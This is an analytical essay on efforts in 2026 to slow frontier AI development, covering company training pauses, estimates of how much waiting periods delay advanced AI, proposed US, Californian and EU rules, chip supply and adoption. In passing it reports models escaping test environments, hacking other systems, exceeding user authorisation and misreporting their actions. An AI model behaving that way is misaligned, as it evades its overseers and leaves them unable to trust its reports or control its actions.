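In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Despite that pressure, two companies have since slowed some of their work.

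OpenAI was the first company to slow down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause: early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra within four weeks.

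Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, never came out. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In separate tests, it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what the user had authorised and at reporting truthfully what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

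The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the model to do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent needs persistence to work for days unsupervised, so the quality that made the model more autonomous also seems to have made it harder to release. But the delay was short, since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

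Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have acted beyond their instructions. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but the models would still be doing AI research, where the forecasters expect autonomy to matter first. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

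Anthropic announced the most specific measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also paused model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the next.

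Amodei opposes a complete stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks it can be built safely. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published their own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Such a limit might not delay SAR, since SAR only has to match the best human researchers.

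### How six weeks becomes three days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because only pretraining stops. Researchers can keep looking for better training methods, running experiments and improving the models they already have. The January run will then benefit from whatever they find. Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman said in a 2025 podcast that a run that starts later also goes faster, because algorithms and chips have improved in the meantime.

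Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead and still hardly change the date when somebody builds a dangerous system. The time may also be useful if it makes the model's weights harder to steal, which the estimate does not measure.

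The estimate covers only the pretraining delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This could slow the company more than the pretraining delay, depending on how many move.

A waiting period has a larger effect for its length because it applies to every new model. Suppose AI's help makes progress speed up exponentially, and researchers always have to work with a model that is L days old. Each time the pace rises 2.7-fold, it then takes about L days longer than it would have without the wait. In general,

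delay ≈ L × ln(how many times faster progress becomes)

If the pace rises tenfold, a 14-day wait causes a delay of about 32 days, and a 60-day wait causes one of about 138. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model and got similar delays for superintelligence, 37 days and 126 days respectively. The delays are this short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

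Lifland expects a 14-day wait to delay SAR by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by about four, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. That would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

According to the formula, a waiting period slows progress only if progress is accelerating, because at a constant pace an older model helps as much as a newer one. If Naam is right that AI's help is too weak to keep progress speeding up, the wait will change little, but there will also be less acceleration to slow.

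Critics want a much longer wait than 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström called the 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

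Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause followed by an international agreement. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that one company could pause first. It would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its competitors did not follow. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. A company that pauses first avoids that problem but risks losing its lead without getting its competitors to pause.

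### What could the law stop, and when?

The US government has already intervened without a new AI law. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in their other requirements, as the table shows. The table also includes a Californian bill from December 2026 and the European Union's AI Act, the only one of the five already in force.

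| Law or proposal | What it would allow or require | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 27 | A cap on computing power for frontier research, and a wait before new models can help with it | From 1 April 2027, if it passes |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Not yet law |
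| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mostly 18 months after it passes |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to slow development, but it may take effect too late. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, well after the forecast dates for SAR. Any federal law also needs the support of President Trump or two thirds of each chamber.

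SB 27 could take effect much sooner. The bill would forbid developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year to use a new model to automate that research until a waiting period had passed. It does not yet specify how long that period would be or what share of their computing power the developers could use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, hope that the bill might delay dangerous AI by a year or so, though they call this quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

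Its biggest loophole is an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below this limit may be better than a larger one from several months earlier, so a company could obey the rule and lose almost nothing. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would not start until October 2028. Even without these problems, April may be too late if SAR arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect (Kokotajlo's median is May).

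The EU's powers are the strongest now in force, but they may not cover AI companies' internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December because their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the EU could keep an autonomous system off the European market but could not stop an American company from using that system to build its successor.

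Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* also reports forecasts of the combined effect of laws and voluntary restraint, made by a panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more. The forecast delay had a median of about four months and a mean of about eight. When Oscar added these delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the median dates for TED-AI became 7 to 9 months later.

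Four panel members gave a 25% to 30% chance that governments would impose a delay of at least a month, and four gave 55% to 70%. The first group tended to expect powerful AI soonest, and presumably thought a delay less likely because governments would have less time to act. Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely on every timeline, so it may make the earliest dates too late.

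### Chips, money and power

Companies also need enough chips, and demand for them is growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that global demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity nearly triples every year. If capacity started at six times demand, demand would catch up in about 20 months. Epoch AI's ranges are so wide that a shortage might already have begun or be four years away.

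A chip shortage would probably hurt customers before it hurt AI research, because each company decides how to divide its own chips. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan so it could keep serving existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But a company can't neglect paying customers for long if it needs their money to buy chips.

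Sevilla and Edelman said in 2025 that the computing power used for the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, and Edelman expected this growth to slow to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Part of the earlier growth came from runs lasting longer each year. That can't continue indefinitely, because developers don't want to wait many months for a model that also needs a lot of work after pretraining.

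Such a slowdown would have only a moderate effect on the forecasts. Growth of 2.75-fold a year is about 63% as fast as fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale. If larger training runs used to contribute half of all progress, as Cotra assumes, overall progress would fall to about 81% of its old pace. If software were also improving three times as fast as before, overall progress would be 1.8 times its old pace, compared with twice without the slowdown. A shortage of chips for experiments could have a larger effect, because it would slow software improvements too.

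AI companies seem to have enough money to keep adding computing power in 2027. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public the same month, enough to cover quarterly losses as large as OpenAI's $10.9 billion in the third quarter for almost two years. Funding after 2027 is less clear. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled. If revenue stopped growing across the industry, investors might not pay for several more years of growth in computing power.

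Local opposition could also limit where companies build data centres. On 3 November American voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes will probably have little effect in 2027, because most of that year's chips will go into buildings that already exist or are under construction, and companies can look for sites elsewhere. They could matter much more for forecasts that rely on fast growth in computing power into the 2030s.

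### Will organisations give up control?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. Companies first have to turn new methods into useful products, and then people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. They point out that factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

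In November 2025 the two and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much more capable kind, which they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and put into use soon. They therefore disagree partly about when strong AGI will exist, and only partly about how quickly organisations change. In Kapoor's 2026 study with Kirgis and others, Claude's research papers were clear rejections, which supports the view that people still have to supply the judgement.

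The slow-adoption argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where AI has to fit into existing institutions, and much weaker for AI research. An AI company that automates its own research needs no outside buyer, its staff know the technology well, and most of the work already takes place on computers. SAR could therefore arrive while the rest of the economy had barely changed. TED-AI may depend more on outside adoption, because it also has to master other professions.

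Consumers are also adopting agents quickly. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported. The agents can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account the user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half. But letting an agent buy groceries is very different from letting it run a company, and these numbers don't measure how often people let the agents act without checking.

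Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about whether businesses would keep checking AI's work. One expected software engineers to go on reviewing most AI-written code, because nobody wants a product that only the AI understands. The other thought that reviewers would get tired of finding nothing wrong, and that customers would choose cheaper products from companies that skipped the review. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew, which fits the second view better. A company may keep a person in charge who approves whatever the AI proposes. People would then still have formal control of the important decisions, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the AI would in effect make them.
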